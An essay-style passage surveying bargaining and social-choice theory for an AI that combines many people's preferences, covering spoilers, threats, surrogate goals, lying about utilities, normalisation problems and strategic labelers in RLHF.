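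(Dᵢu)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = the maximum of u(xᵢ, x′, y) over all possible x′.

Kosoy calls this "denosing". The bloc now bargains as though the man were already suffering, so its members gain nothing in this round from making him suffer. The parties start from the fallback in which everyone dies and reach a provisional agreement. In the second round, the AI restores the original utility functions and uses the provisional agreement as the new fallback. People can still trade. If Alice's utopia contains something that she barely cares about but Bob finds revolting, and his contains something similar that bothers her, they can agree to remove both. The bloc would have to offer the man something he valued more than being left alone.

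The procedure depends on clearly separating one person's experiences from another's. A reader pointed out that someone might want to experience another person's suffering in every detail, as part of his own life. If the AI grants this, it may have to create a suffering copy of the victim. Kosoy hopes that a more rigorous theory could rule out running other people's minds in this way, but she hasn't developed one.

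The rewriting also leaves wishes about y unchanged, so an unusual person could still block the first agreement for a reason unrelated to anyone's experiences. Kosoy suggests ignoring outliers' wishes about y as well. The AI would have to identify outliers after all, and a rule aimed at people who would accept everyone's death might also apply to altruists who fear that the future will contain extreme suffering.

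### The Paretian liberal

A proof from 1970 shows that something has to give when people have both private rights and wishes about each other. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, argued that whether you sleep on your back or your belly should be up to you, even if a nosy majority disagrees. The economist then proved that no rule for ranking outcomes can always meet three conditions:

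- It works for any preferences people might have.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- At least two people each have some private matter, a choice between two outcomes, on which their own preference settles the ranking.

Sen's example involves a prude, a lewd man and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

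Whether the prude or nobody reads the book concerns only the prude, and he would rather not read it, so nobody should. Whether the lewd man or nobody reads it is likewise the lewd man's decision, and he would rather read it, so he should. But both men would rather have the prude read the book than the lewd man. The rule must therefore rank the prude reading above the lewd man reading, the lewd man reading above nobody reading, and nobody reading above the prude reading, so whichever outcome it picks, another ranks higher.

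Later work offers no easy way to avoid this conflict. The philosopher Hun Chung proved that it can persist even when people understand and describe the same events differently, according to the science site Mapping Ignorance.

An AI that protects everyone's private life must therefore sometimes either pass up a Pareto improvement or let people trade their rights away. Kosoy's two rounds allow the trade. In the first round, the lewd man bargains as though the prude were reading the book too, so only his own taste for it matters, and he reads it. In the second, both men prefer that the prude read it instead, and the AI can arrange that. This seems acceptable if both men actually agree to it. It is more troubling if the AI infers the agreement from their utility functions and then makes the prude finish a book he wants to put down.

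Another reply, inspired by John Stuart Mill, applies the Pareto condition first to the choice of a code of rights, and then only to choices that comply with that code. People could agree on the code at the start, and the AI would later pass up some mutual gains rather than break it.

### Influence over what the AI wants for you

Cederborg goes further and holds that an AI is safe only if each person has influence over the goals it adopts about them. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that a clever AI that wanted to hurt an ordinary person, Steve, would find ways around most restrictions on its actions, so Steve needs protection when the AI adopts its goals. The argument applies even if Steve isn't selfish, because the AI could also hurt him by targeting whatever he cares about.

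Cederborg argues that this condition is incompatible with any AI that simply does what a group wants. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he stops liking it. They all feel equally strongly, disagree about nothing else, and have no views about individual freedom. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, but one that gives him influence over its goals about him will leave him alone.

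Kosoy's recursive fallback would barely help Dave. Suppose he and the others each get 1 if they have their way and 0 if they don't. With one other person, Dave has a 1/2 chance of staying as he is. With two others, his chance drops to 1/6, because each of them already expects to win half the time if the other is missing. With three it is 1/24, and with ten it is about one in forty million. The same feature that limits a lone spoiler gives Dave almost no protection as a lone dissenter, even though the dispute is about his own character. Denosing would protect him much better, since in the first round the others would bargain as though he had already changed.

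According to Cederborg, we expect a group's will to be good for its members because we imagine the group as a being that would object to cruelty. He compares this to expecting that whatever is good for a man must be good for his cells, when the man might want to upload his mind to a computer and let every cell die. His argument still allows for a procedure that combines everyone's wishes but gives each person special influence over his own life, though Cederborg wouldn't call the result a group AI.

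He suggests such a rule in a comment on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. The AI would take account of a preference about Steve only if it counts as concern for his well-being, or if Steve would approve of the AI doing so. Bill's wish that everyone suffer would fail both tests. The rule would also prevent deals that harm a third person. Cederborg imagines fanatics who offer to spare mild heretics who convert and vote to let the AI torture those who refuse. Without the rule, accepting may be the only way the mild heretics can protect themselves.

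Unlike Kosoy's first round, this rule keeps people's compassion for each other from the start. But someone has to decide what counts as concern. A fanatic may sincerely believe that punishment will save Steve's soul. Cederborg also describes two animal rights activists, one who opposes all suffering and one who really wants to punish people for their impure morals. He points out that nobody could tell them apart in a political debate. An AI that could read their motives might do better, if its designers had the right idea of well-being.

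The AI would also have to recognise which preferences are about Steve. Bob could describe his wish to see heretics punished as a wish for an ethical AI, but granting it would hurt Steve just as much. If the AI instead treated every preference that affects Steve as a preference about him, he could object to almost anything it did for anyone else.

Cederborg calls individual influence necessary but not sufficient for safety. An AI with no goals about Steve might still destroy his home because it needed the land.

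## Threats made to win concessions

Kosoy designed her fallback to ignore threats, but parties who negotiate for themselves can still make threats. These parties would rather not carry out their threats, unlike spoilers, who want the harm itself.

### How an unused threat moves the agreement

Suppose Ada and Ben can share 10 units of money in any proportion, and each unit is worth the same to both. If nothing happens when the talks fail, the fallback is (0, 0) and the Nash rule gives them 5 each. Now suppose Ada commits herself to doing something that costs her 1 and Ben 7 unless they agree. The fallback becomes (−1, −7), a total of −8. An agreement improves on that total by 18, and each of them gets half of the improvement, so Ada ends up with −1 + 9 = 8 and Ben with −7 + 9 = 2. Ada gets 3 more than she would have without the threat, even though she never carries it out.

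Nash's 1953 model makes this choice part of the bargaining. Each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. Together these commitments determine the fallback, and Nash's earlier rule then divides the gains over it. If the fallback is (d₁, d₂), Ada gets

5 + (d₁ − d₂)/2,

and Ben gets the rest. So all that matters when Ada chooses her threat is the difference between her fallback and Ben's. Hurting both of them by 7 would gain her nothing. Hurting him by 7 at a cost of 1 widens the difference by 6, and she gains half of that.

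*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives a general formula, the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. Let M be the largest total payoff the two parties could produce together. Let V be the result of an imaginary contest in which the first party tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's, and the second tries to minimize that difference. The first party gets M/2 + V/2 and the second gets M/2 − V/2. For Ada and Ben, M is 10 and V is 6, which gives (8, 2) again. Several older theories, including Nash's, give the same result when two parties know all the payoffs and can pay each other.

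In one of their examples, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, with sales of 40 hot dogs, and a beach, with sales of 100. The first makes $1 on each hot dog and the second makes $2, and they split the sales if they choose the same place. They earn the most in total, $240, if the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach. In the contest over the difference in earnings, both go to the beach, where the first earns $50 and the second $100. V is therefore −50, and the CoCo value is $95 for the first seller and $145 for the second. The first earns $40 at the airport and receives $55 from the second for staying away from the beach.

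This seems like a reasonable deal between competitors, but the formula would treat a seller who could burn down the other's stall the same as one who could take some of the other's customers.

### A fallback that the parties would really choose

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the forum writer Diffractor objects that the CoCo value gives people a reason to invent ever nastier ways to hurt each other. If Ada finds a way to hurt Ben that costs her nothing, and he would pay $1,000 to avoid it, the CoCo value gives her $500 for not doing it.

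To avoid this, we have to give up one of the conditions that single out the CoCo value. Kalai and Kalai prove that, when both parties know the payoffs, it is the only rule that meets five of them:

- The parties achieve the largest possible total.
- Adding a constant to someone's payoffs adds the same constant to what that person gets.
- If one party does better than the other however they play, the rule gives that party at least as much.
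- Adding an action that only duplicates a mixture of existing ones makes no difference.
- Losing an action never helps the party that loses it.

Diffractor rejects the last condition, arguing that an extra option can reasonably make someone worse off. The example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. If one car has no steering wheel, through no fault of its driver, any sensible opponent will swerve. Once that driver gets a wheel, the opponent can demand that he sometimes swerve too.

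Diffractor's first alternative keeps the equal division of gains but changes the fallback. Each side's action in the fallback must be its best response to what the other does, judged only by what happens after talks fail. Ada would no longer give up 1 to hurt Ben, so the fallback returns to (0, 0) and they get 5 each. The hot-dog sellers' fallback already meets this condition, because each earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so their deal stays the same.

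The fallback is a correlated equilibrium, in which each party follows instructions from a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, and neither can gain by disobeying. There are usually many such equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. Suppose that in Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve, they each get 0, and if neither does, they each get −100. One equilibrium gives (5, −1), another gives (−1, 5), and a coin toss between them gives (2, 2) on average. The total is 4 in every case, the highest possible, so the drivers have nothing left to bargain over and the choice of fallback determines the outcome.

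Larger groups cause a further problem. The usual way to divide gains among many parties is the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it would add if the parties joined one at a time in a random order. Calculating it requires knowing what every possible coalition could earn without the rest. The CoCo version bases this on a contest between the coalition and everybody else. With Diffractor's fallback, what a coalition could earn depends on whether the outsiders unite, split into teams or fight each other, and the proposal doesn't specify which.

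One reader also questioned the test itself, arguing that a party can choose its policy in advance, so committing to a harmful act is a real option. He added that the test gives parties a reason to change their preferences before bargaining starts. If Ada came to enjoy hurting Ben, so that she gained 1 from it instead of losing 1, her threat would pass the test. The fallback would be (1, −7), and she would get 9. People can't easily change what they enjoy, but someone who builds an AI to negotiate for them might be able to choose its goals.

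### The ROSE value

In 2022 Diffractor proposed another rule, the ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"). In the simplest case, only Ben can act and Ada can only pay him. Suppose his favourite action gives her 10 and him 41, while another gives her 50 and him 30. The second has a larger total, so Ada pays him 11 to choose it, plus a token amount as an incentive. He still gets 41 and she gets 39. A threat gains him nothing, because the payment depends only on how much his favourite action is worth to him.

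For this simple case, Diffractor proves that no other rule meets five conditions. Each party gets at least what it could guarantee alone, the total is as large as possible, duplicate actions don't matter, extra actions never hurt Ben, and giving Ben a way to destroy Ada's payoff without losing anything himself changes nothing.

When both can act, the rule averages over who moves first. The first mover commits to an action and pays the other party just enough to respond in the way that maximises their total. If S₁ is the most that Ada could gain by moving first and S₂ the most that Ben could, Ada gets

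M/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2.

This is the CoCo formula with a different contest. Attacking Ben lowers the total by the 7 he loses, but it also lowers what Ada has to leave him by 7. These effects cancel, and the attack still costs her 1, so it can't raise S₁. She and Ben get 5 each whether or not she can attack.

One reader objected that the rule would ruin an honest baker. Once he has baked a loaf that he can only sell to one customer or throw away, he gets one cent for it, however hungry she is. The reader's own solution was for them to agree on a price before he buys the flour. So the rule can give a poor return to anyone who invests before bargaining.

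Diffractor first extended the rule to larger groups by treating each coalition as a single player and then using the Shapley value. This fails in an example where several people share a house with a bomb. The bomb counts as a player and gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. The rule gives it slightly more than −1, so it explodes, which guarantees it 0. The final version of the rule takes every possible order of the players, lets each player extract what it can from those who come later, and averages the results. Diffractor proves that each player then gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone, and that the ability to destroy others' payoffs without lowering one's own still has no effect.

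That protection covers only one kind of threat, and Diffractor admits that others can still work, including some conditional ones. Diffractor later described a different candidate that avoids this problem but needs much more study. The proofs for larger groups assume that people can pay each other in something they all value at a constant rate. Diffractor has not yet proved that a solution always exists when such payments are impossible. Even with two parties, there can be several solutions, and the parties may disagree about which to use.

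### Answering an unfair demand

All these rules tell an arbitrator how to divide the gains, but Ada might ignore the arbitrator and demand 8. If Ben always gives in, he will get more such demands, but if he always refuses, he also gets nothing from people who have made an honest mistake about what is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky suggested that people should accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one.

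In a later version of his policy, the responder accepts unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose one person proposes how to split 12 units, and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. If the responder thinks 6:6 is fair and the proposer asks for 7, he accepts with a probability just under 6/7. She can then expect just under 7 × 6/7 = 6 units, so she doesn't gain by asking for more than 6. He sets the probabilities for larger demands so that her expected share falls slightly further as she asks for more. This table gives one possible set of acceptance rates.

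| She asks for | Chance that he accepts | She can expect | He can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 85% | 5.95 | 4.25 |
| 8 | 74% | 5.92 | 2.96 |
| 10 | 59% | 5.90 | 1.18 |

When the disagreement is small, this policy preserves most of the gains that flat refusal would lose, without rewarding her for exaggerating.

This policy leads to larger losses against a threat. If Ada demands 8 and threatens to impose payoffs of −1 on herself and −7 on Ben otherwise, Ben has to give in with a probability just under two thirds to keep her expected payoff below the fair 5. His own expected payoff is then about −1, whereas he would get 2 by always giving in. The policy is worthwhile only if it usually deters people like Ada from making the threat, so they must know about it beforehand and believe Ben will follow it. Ben also needs to know Ada's payoffs to work out how often to give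 in.

Some writers hope that AIs could make a policy of never giving in to threats believable by letting others read their code. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when extortion works, argues that this may not help the victim. The threatener may read that the target never gives in and leave it alone, but the target may equally read that the threatener always carries out its threats, and give in. The analysis finds no obvious solution even when each side can predict the other perfectly.

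### When the parties disagree about what is fair

Yudkowsky's policy assumes that each side already has some idea of a fair outcome. He calls this a "magical" solution and doesn't say where it comes from. Suppose Ada sincerely thinks 7:5 is fair because she did more of the work, while Ben thinks 6:6 is. Under the policy, Ben accepts her proposal 85% of the time, and she has no reason to take his occasional refusals as punishment.

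In the discussion of the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong suggested that each party should receive what the other thinks it deserves. Ada would get the 6 that Ben considers fair for her, and Ben would get the 5 that she considers fair for him. They waste one unit, but both do better than under the random policy, where they can expect 5.95 and 4.25. Another commenter warned that, since Ada's claim doesn't affect her own payoff, a malicious Ada could claim all 12 units and leave Ben with nothing. Even a small penalty for unfair claims would discourage this, which is an advantage of Yudkowsky's version. *Cooperative Oracles* extends his idea to games with several players, where each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited.

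The parties might also disagree about whether threats should count. If Ada believes in the CoCo value and has a weapon, she and Ben will sincerely disagree about what is fair: she will think it is 8:2, and he will think it is 5:5. Armstrong's rule would give Ada 5 units and Ben 2, wasting 3 of the 10. Neither Armstrong's rule nor Yudkowsky's determines which split is fair, though both keep Ada from gaining from her view.

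### Making failure less costly

With policies like these, talks will sometimes fail and someone may carry out a threat. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The basic idea is to make conflict less harmful while everyone commits to bargain as if it were as harmful as before, which doesn't require the parties to agree on what is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in 2026.

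One way to reduce the harm from threats is to give an AI a surrogate goal. Suppose Ben's AI negotiates for him and treats the destruction of a worthless statue as seriously as a real loss of 7. If Ada would lose only 0.5 by smashing the statue, she prefers to threaten that. If she demands 8, and the AI gives in nine times out of ten, as it would have with the original threat, her expected gain rises from 7.1 to 7.15 and Ben's rises from 1.1 to 1.8. Ben does better because he no longer suffers a real loss when his AI refuses, but Ada still profits from making threats.

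Another method is a renegotiation program, which bargains as it otherwise would but proposes a less damaging outcome if the result is conflict. The agenda gives the example of two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and by default one of them sets off a doomsday device. If both use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fight for control, but without the device.

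*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains when each side would choose such a program for itself. It summarises a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, who prove that, under certain assumptions, neither side does worse than if it had accepted its least favourite efficient deal. In their example, two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would reduce each country's payoff by 50. Either country's worst efficient deal is to give up the whole territory and get 0, so the guarantee only ensures that neither ends up with less than 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues can't guarantee more, because a country might reasonably believe that holding out for everything will work. Their assumptions include that both sides commit at the same time, know all the payoffs and can verify each other's commitments.

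The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses several limits, including that the parties may prefer different improvements and fail to adopt the same one. If conflict does less harm, they may also be tempted to demand more, much as insurance can make people careless. If Ada responds to the surrogate goal by demanding 9, and Ben's AI still gives in nine times out of ten, Ben can expect only 0.9, less than he had without the statue. He should therefore take part only if doing so won't raise her demands. The agenda offers two working definitions of this condition. In one, a party's demands must not depend on whether the other side takes part, and in the other, they must not depend on whether the party expects the other side to take part. The agenda leaves open which is necessary.

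People could also rule out these methods by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. A surrogate goal also arguably works only if the AI adopts it before making other bargaining commitments. The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it isn't confident enough to leave the matter to them.

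### An AI that bargains for billions

Designers who simulate a bargain would have little reason to use the CoCo value, which would give more of the future to anyone with a dangerous weapon. But a government that has such a weapon may reject a fallback that ignores the weapon. One of Diffractor's readers suggested that the fallback should match what would really happen if the bargaining failed, so that everyone has a reason to take part. He acknowledged that this is difficult because nobody observes the outcome of a conflict that an agreement has prevented. If a government would never really attack, a bargain that ignores its threat leaves it no worse off than walking out would, but it may still insist that it would attack.

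The designers would also need a baseline to tell threats from ordinary bargaining. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests asking what each party would have done if it had simply maximised its own utility. By that standard, a country that refuses to share its water is bargaining if it needs the water and threatening if it would otherwise have let it flow. One odd result is that a law punishing people for not helping in an emergency would count as extortion of anyone too selfish to help, even though most people benefit from the law.

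Large groups can also put pressure on each other by threatening to leave. Ray and Vohra (2024) treat what a coalition could get by itself as the minimum the agreement must give it, not as a fallback. Suppose three people share 9 units and would get 3 each. If two of them could secure 5 by leaving together, nothing changes, since they already get 6 between them. If they could secure 8, they get 4 each and the third person gets 1. A small increase in a group's power therefore often gains it nothing, which weakens the motive to build up power, at least until the group could get more by leaving than it already receives. This approach addresses threats to leave, but not threats to do damage.

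Diffractor's final rule covers damage, but it averages over every order in which the players could move. Ten players can move in more than 3.6 million orders, and each order involves a chain of calculations in which every player anticipates those who move later. An AI serving billions of people could sample some of the orders, but even one would be far too long to work through exactly. The AI would have to group people together, and the bomb example shows that treating a group as one player can leave a member with less than it could get alone.

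An AI that represents billions of people may also have to bargain with a rival AI or a hostile state. It might adopt a policy like Yudkowsky's and sometimes refuse to give in to threats. Ben bears the risk of his own refusal, but the harm from the AI's refusal might fall on a single city, while everyone else benefits from the AI's reputation for resisting. The people of that city would have good reason to want a say in the policy before anyone threatens them, and perhaps a promise of help from everyone else if the AI refuses on their behalf.

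Having a single representative doesn't obviously make people safer from threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares a threat to one person who has $10,000 with threats to ten people who have $1,000 each. If the ten don't cooperate, the threatener can threaten them one at a time. If they reliably retaliate together, he has less to gain from threatening each of them than from threatening the one person, and as much to lose. Threatening all ten at once may not work either, because each hopes that the others will pay, and paying is useless if someone else's refusal triggers the harm anyway. A single AI representing everyone solves the problem of organising retaliation, but it gives the threatener one target that can hand over everything.

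## False and extreme utility functions

A bargaining rule can go wrong even without threats, because it depends on people's utility functions. If people report their own, they can lie. Even if everyone is honest, one person with very unusual preferences can outweigh billions of others under some rules.

### A lie that decides the bargain

Suppose the fallback is (0, 0) and an AI can bring about two outcomes, worth (10, 4) and (4, 10) to Ada and Ben, or any gamble between them. If both report honestly, the Nash rule picks an even gamble, which is worth 7 to each. Now suppose Ben claims that the first outcome is worth −5 to him, which is worse than no agreement. On these reports, the product of the gains is largest when the first outcome has no chance at all, so the AI brings about the second. Ben gets 10, and Ada, who told the truth, gets 4. (These numbers are an illustration.)

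*Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) proves that a party who knows the others' preferences can make the Nash rule or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule pick any outcome that everyone prefers to the fallback, by misreporting his own utilities. He reports that every other such outcome would leave him worse off than the fallback. The rule can't pick those outcomes, so only the one he wants is left.

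Armstrong notes that the liar may have to report a very low number, because the Nash rule can pick gambles. If Ben said −1, for instance, the AI would still give the first outcome a 12% chance, and −5 is barely low enough. Armstrong adds that under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the liar must also make his largest possible gain look unchanged, which he can do by claiming to love something the other party hates.

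The proof doesn't depend on the number of parties. In a single bargain among billions, one person could remove an outcome from consideration by claiming that he would prefer no agreement to it. This gives him the power of a holdout without anyone being able to see that he is one.

If Ada also lies and reports −5 for the second outcome, the two lies cancel and the AI returns to the even gamble. But Ben can then raise his true payoff from 7 to 7.8 by reporting −15. If Ada also reports −15, no gamble appears to leave both of them above the fallback, and they both get 0. Armstrong expects the fallback to be the usual result when both sides lie.

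A bargainer can sometimes choose the best lie without knowing anything about the other side. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, describes an earlier result about two people who use the Nash rule to divide a single good. Whatever the other person reports, each does best by claiming to be as willing to take risks as the rules allow. This lie may do little harm. If both claim not to mind risk, they get half each, which is more than a cautious person would get by being honest.

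### Why efficient rules reward some lies

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. An earlier post by Armstrong, *in the pareto world liars prosper*, shows that no rule for two people is strategyproof if it always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome and treats the two symmetrically.

The proof uses two situations. In the first, the options are worth (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.95, 0.95), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55) to Ada and Ben, so the rule has to pick (0.95, 0.95). Suppose Ben claims this option is worth only 0.4 to him. The Pareto-optimal outcomes now appear to lie on two lines, one from (0, 1) to (0.95, 0.4) and another from there to (1, 0). Any gamble on the first line would really give Ben more than 0.95, so the rule has to pick something on the second line to avoid rewarding his lie.

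In the other situation, the options are worth (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.55, 0.55), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), so the rule has to pick (0.55, 0.55). If Ada claims that the last two are worth 0.6 and 0.95 to her, the reports are identical to the ones Ben produced in the first situation. The rule must again pick something on the second line, which actually gives Ada at least 0.6. The rule therefore rewards either Ben's lie or Ada's.

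In *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong extends his result to every rule that depends only on the fallback and the reported utilities. A liar who knows the other party's preferences can get any outcome that the rule would produce between that party and some possible partner. This doesn't always hurt the honest party. If a coin toss decides who chooses, the winner gets whatever he says he wants, so he has no reason to lie.

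Armstrong suspects that only variants of this lottery are strategyproof, and they lose most of the gains from trade. If a third outcome worth (8, 8) became available to Ada and Ben, the Nash rule would pick it, but a coin toss would still give them only 7 each on average. The loss can be much larger in bigger groups.

### A man who wants exactly one thing

Suppose instead that the AI knows what everyone really wants. Its designers might avoid bargaining by having it add up people's utilities on a common scale. The simplest scale assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best.

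*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues against this with an example about moral theories. Sophie has 1% confidence that lying is always wrong and 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. On the common scale, a lie is as bad under the first theory as those lives of agony are under the second, so she shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. The first theory gets too much influence because an everyday choice spans its whole scale.

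The paper proposes rescaling utility functions so that they all have the same variance, the average squared distance of the options' utilities from their mean. One of its arguments is that this gives the functions an "equal say", in one sense of the term. A function that gives every option the same utility has no influence on the choice. When the number of options is finite, a function's distance from this flat one is proportional to its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so functions with the same variance are equally far from having no influence.

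In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg describes a problem with applying this to people. He imagines a man who wants the AI to create one exact successor and is equally dissatisfied with every alternative. Ordinary people have many options close to their best and many close to their worst, but this man has only one good option. Cederborg argues that the man would outvote billions of people, even if his option were the worst possible one for all of them.

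Suppose there are N options, and the man gives his favourite 1 and the others 0. The mean is 1/N and the variance is (1/N)(1 − 1/N), so the standard deviation is roughly 1/√N when N is large. To raise it to 1, the AI multiplies his utilities by about √N, which makes the gap between his favourite and every other option about √N. Someone who gives 1 to half the options and 0 to the rest has a standard deviation of 1/2, so her gap becomes 2. If m people like her oppose him, their combined loss from his option is 2m. He wins if √N > 2m, or N > 4m².

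For eight billion opponents, this takes about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. Cederborg considers successor AIs that give each person's representative anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes. Varying the votes of just two people produces about 10⁴⁰ designs, which is more than enough.

The man also wins under two other methods the paper considers. One equalises the average distance from the median option, and the other equalises the average difference between two options. This table applies the same arithmetic to each method.

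| What the method equalises | The man's gap | An opponent's gap | Options he needs to outvote eight billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range from worst to best | 1 | 1 | He never can |
| Variance | √N | 2 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Average distance from the median | N | 2 | 16 billion |
| Average difference between two options | N/2 | 2 | 32 billion |

So the 0-to-1 scale, which gave Sophie's minor theory too much influence, is the only one of these that stops him. The other methods reduce the influence of people who divide all options into good and bad, but greatly increase the influence of anyone who cares about very few options. This matters much less for an individual choosing between ten actions, because the gap for a single favourite is then only 3.3.

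Unlike a spoiler, the man may not care what happens to anyone else. Cederborg thinks it is hard to predict what such an unusual mind would ask for, but it could include harm to others.

If the AI relied on people's reports, an ordinary person could also gain influence by pretending to be like him, naming one exact future and claiming to be indifferent among the rest. If everyone did this, all the gaps would be √N, and the AI would pick whichever future the most people named.

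### How many options are there?

The man's power depends on N, which varies with how designers count the options. Two successor AIs that differ only in the colour of a warning light could count as two options or as one. If designers sorted all the designs into a thousand types and the man wanted one of those, his gap would be about 32 and he could outvote only fifteen people.

*Statistical normalization methods* avoids simple counting by giving each option a weight. It suggests using the probability that the decision-maker would assign to the option before seeing any evidence. The man then wins if his option's weight is below 1/(4m²). But different people would start with different probabilities, so a group needs to agree on one set of weights. The paper argues that any method of combining people's preferences under uncertainty needs shared probabilities anyway. This is true, but whoever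 chooses the probabilities also decides how much influence the man has.

*Best utility normalisation method to date?* raises a similar problem for a method that compares each person's best result with the result of acting at random. Choosing at random among an AI's possible outputs differs from choosing at random among outcomes, because many outputs may lead to the same outcome.

The Nash rule doesn't need a count. If the fallback is worth 0 to everyone and the man's option is worth 0 to his m opponents, the rule gives that option a chance of 1 in m + 1, which is his share of the population. But Armstrong showed that a liar could control the Nash rule too, so it protects people from this man only if the AI can tell what everyone really wants.

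### Finding out what people really want

One remedy Armstrong lists in *Lying in negotiations* is to discover the other party's true preferences from its history, reactions or code. For people, an AI could use records of what they did before anyone knew it would use them, since those records wouldn't contain lies meant for the AI. But someone's shopping and voting history might reveal very little about whether she would want her mind copied, or how she would want the resources of other galaxies to be shared.

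A powerful AI might instead read preferences from people's brains, or use a reliable lie detector. A lie detector could still miss people who have deceived themselves. People could also change their preferences before the AI examined them, perhaps by training themselves to hate a compromise, and would then pass any test of sincerity. None of these methods would help against the man with one favourite, because he is telling the truth.

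Armstrong also suggests hiding your preferences, since the liar in his proof needs to know them. Taking part in many separate trades helps too, because it is hard to invent one set of preferences that exploits every partner. An AI that chooses its goals in a single bargain among everyone doesn't get this second protection. Preferences would also be hard to keep secret if people have to see the reports to check that the AI has followed the rule.

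Designers could also give each person an AI advocate that knows her real preferences and argues for her. She would have no reason to lie to it, and skilled negotiators would lose their advantage. But the advocates would have the same reasons to lie to each other as their clients did, and they might be better at lying.

### Lying to an AI in training

Developers already train AI systems on reports from people who could lie. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human labelers compare pairs of answers, and developers train the system to give answers that a model of the labelers' preferences scores highly. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what happens when labelers try to influence the result.

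In one of their examples, two labelers compare answers that have two features, which we can call detail and warmth. The first labeler cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Answer A has 1/2 of each, while answer B has 3/4 of detail and no warmth. If both labelers are honest, a method that maximises their total utility picks A, because its total is 1 and B's is 3/4. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A's total falls to 1/2 and the method picks B. Her true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the other labeler's falls from 1/2 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labelers can also manipulate a method that maximises the worst-off labeler's utility.

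They prove that one strategic labeler can destroy nearly all the value of the result. She claims to care intensely about a feature that actually matters to nobody, and the method picks an answer with a lot of it. The example depends on the others having weak preferences. Each of the other k − 1 labelers feels only 1/(k − 1) as strongly as the system allows, so one who claims the maximum can match all of them together.

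*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes another way labelers could manipulate training, which Siththaranjan and colleagues identified. When labelers differ in ways the system can't observe, standard training implicitly combines their preferences by the Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how many others it beats, so a labeler may be able to help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

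Making the method strategyproof can also reduce total utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, any strategyproof method in some cases achieves only 1/k of the best possible total utility. With 100 labelers, that is 1%, and collecting more data doesn't raise it.

The proof uses theorems about voting by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. Any strategyproof voting rule, even one that uses chance, must be a lottery over rules in which either one fixed voter decides or only two fixed options can win. Suppose 100 labelers all have different favourites but share a second choice that each likes almost as much. The second choice has a total utility of nearly 100, while each favourite has a total of about 1, because the other 99 labelers get almost nothing from it. A labeler who decides alone always picks their own favourite. If there are enough options, a rule that allows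 only two of them to win will usually exclude the shared second choice too. This is a worst case, and labelers with more similar tastes would lose much less.

### Using the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the AI can raise or lower each feature of its behaviour independently of the others. Their method first estimates how much each labeler values each feature and how uncertain that estimate is. It then considers the median of the labelers' values for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that fit the data.

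A median is much harder to manipulate than an average. If five labelers value a feature at −3, −1, 2, 4 and 5, the median is 2. If the last labeler claims 500 instead of 5, the median is still 2, but the average rises from 1.4 to 100.4.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because a labeler can still gain by lying when the estimates contain errors. The limit on this gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The result can also fall short of the best total, and the bound on this shortfall includes a term that grows with k√(d/n), where k is the number of labelers. With ten times as many labelers, each would have to make about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep this term steady.

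The independence assumption is demanding because an AI can't always make an answer more detailed without also making it longer. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. When the AI can move each feature freely and knows the labelers' values exactly, the direction it moves each one depends only on whether the median is positive or negative, which amounts to a majority vote.

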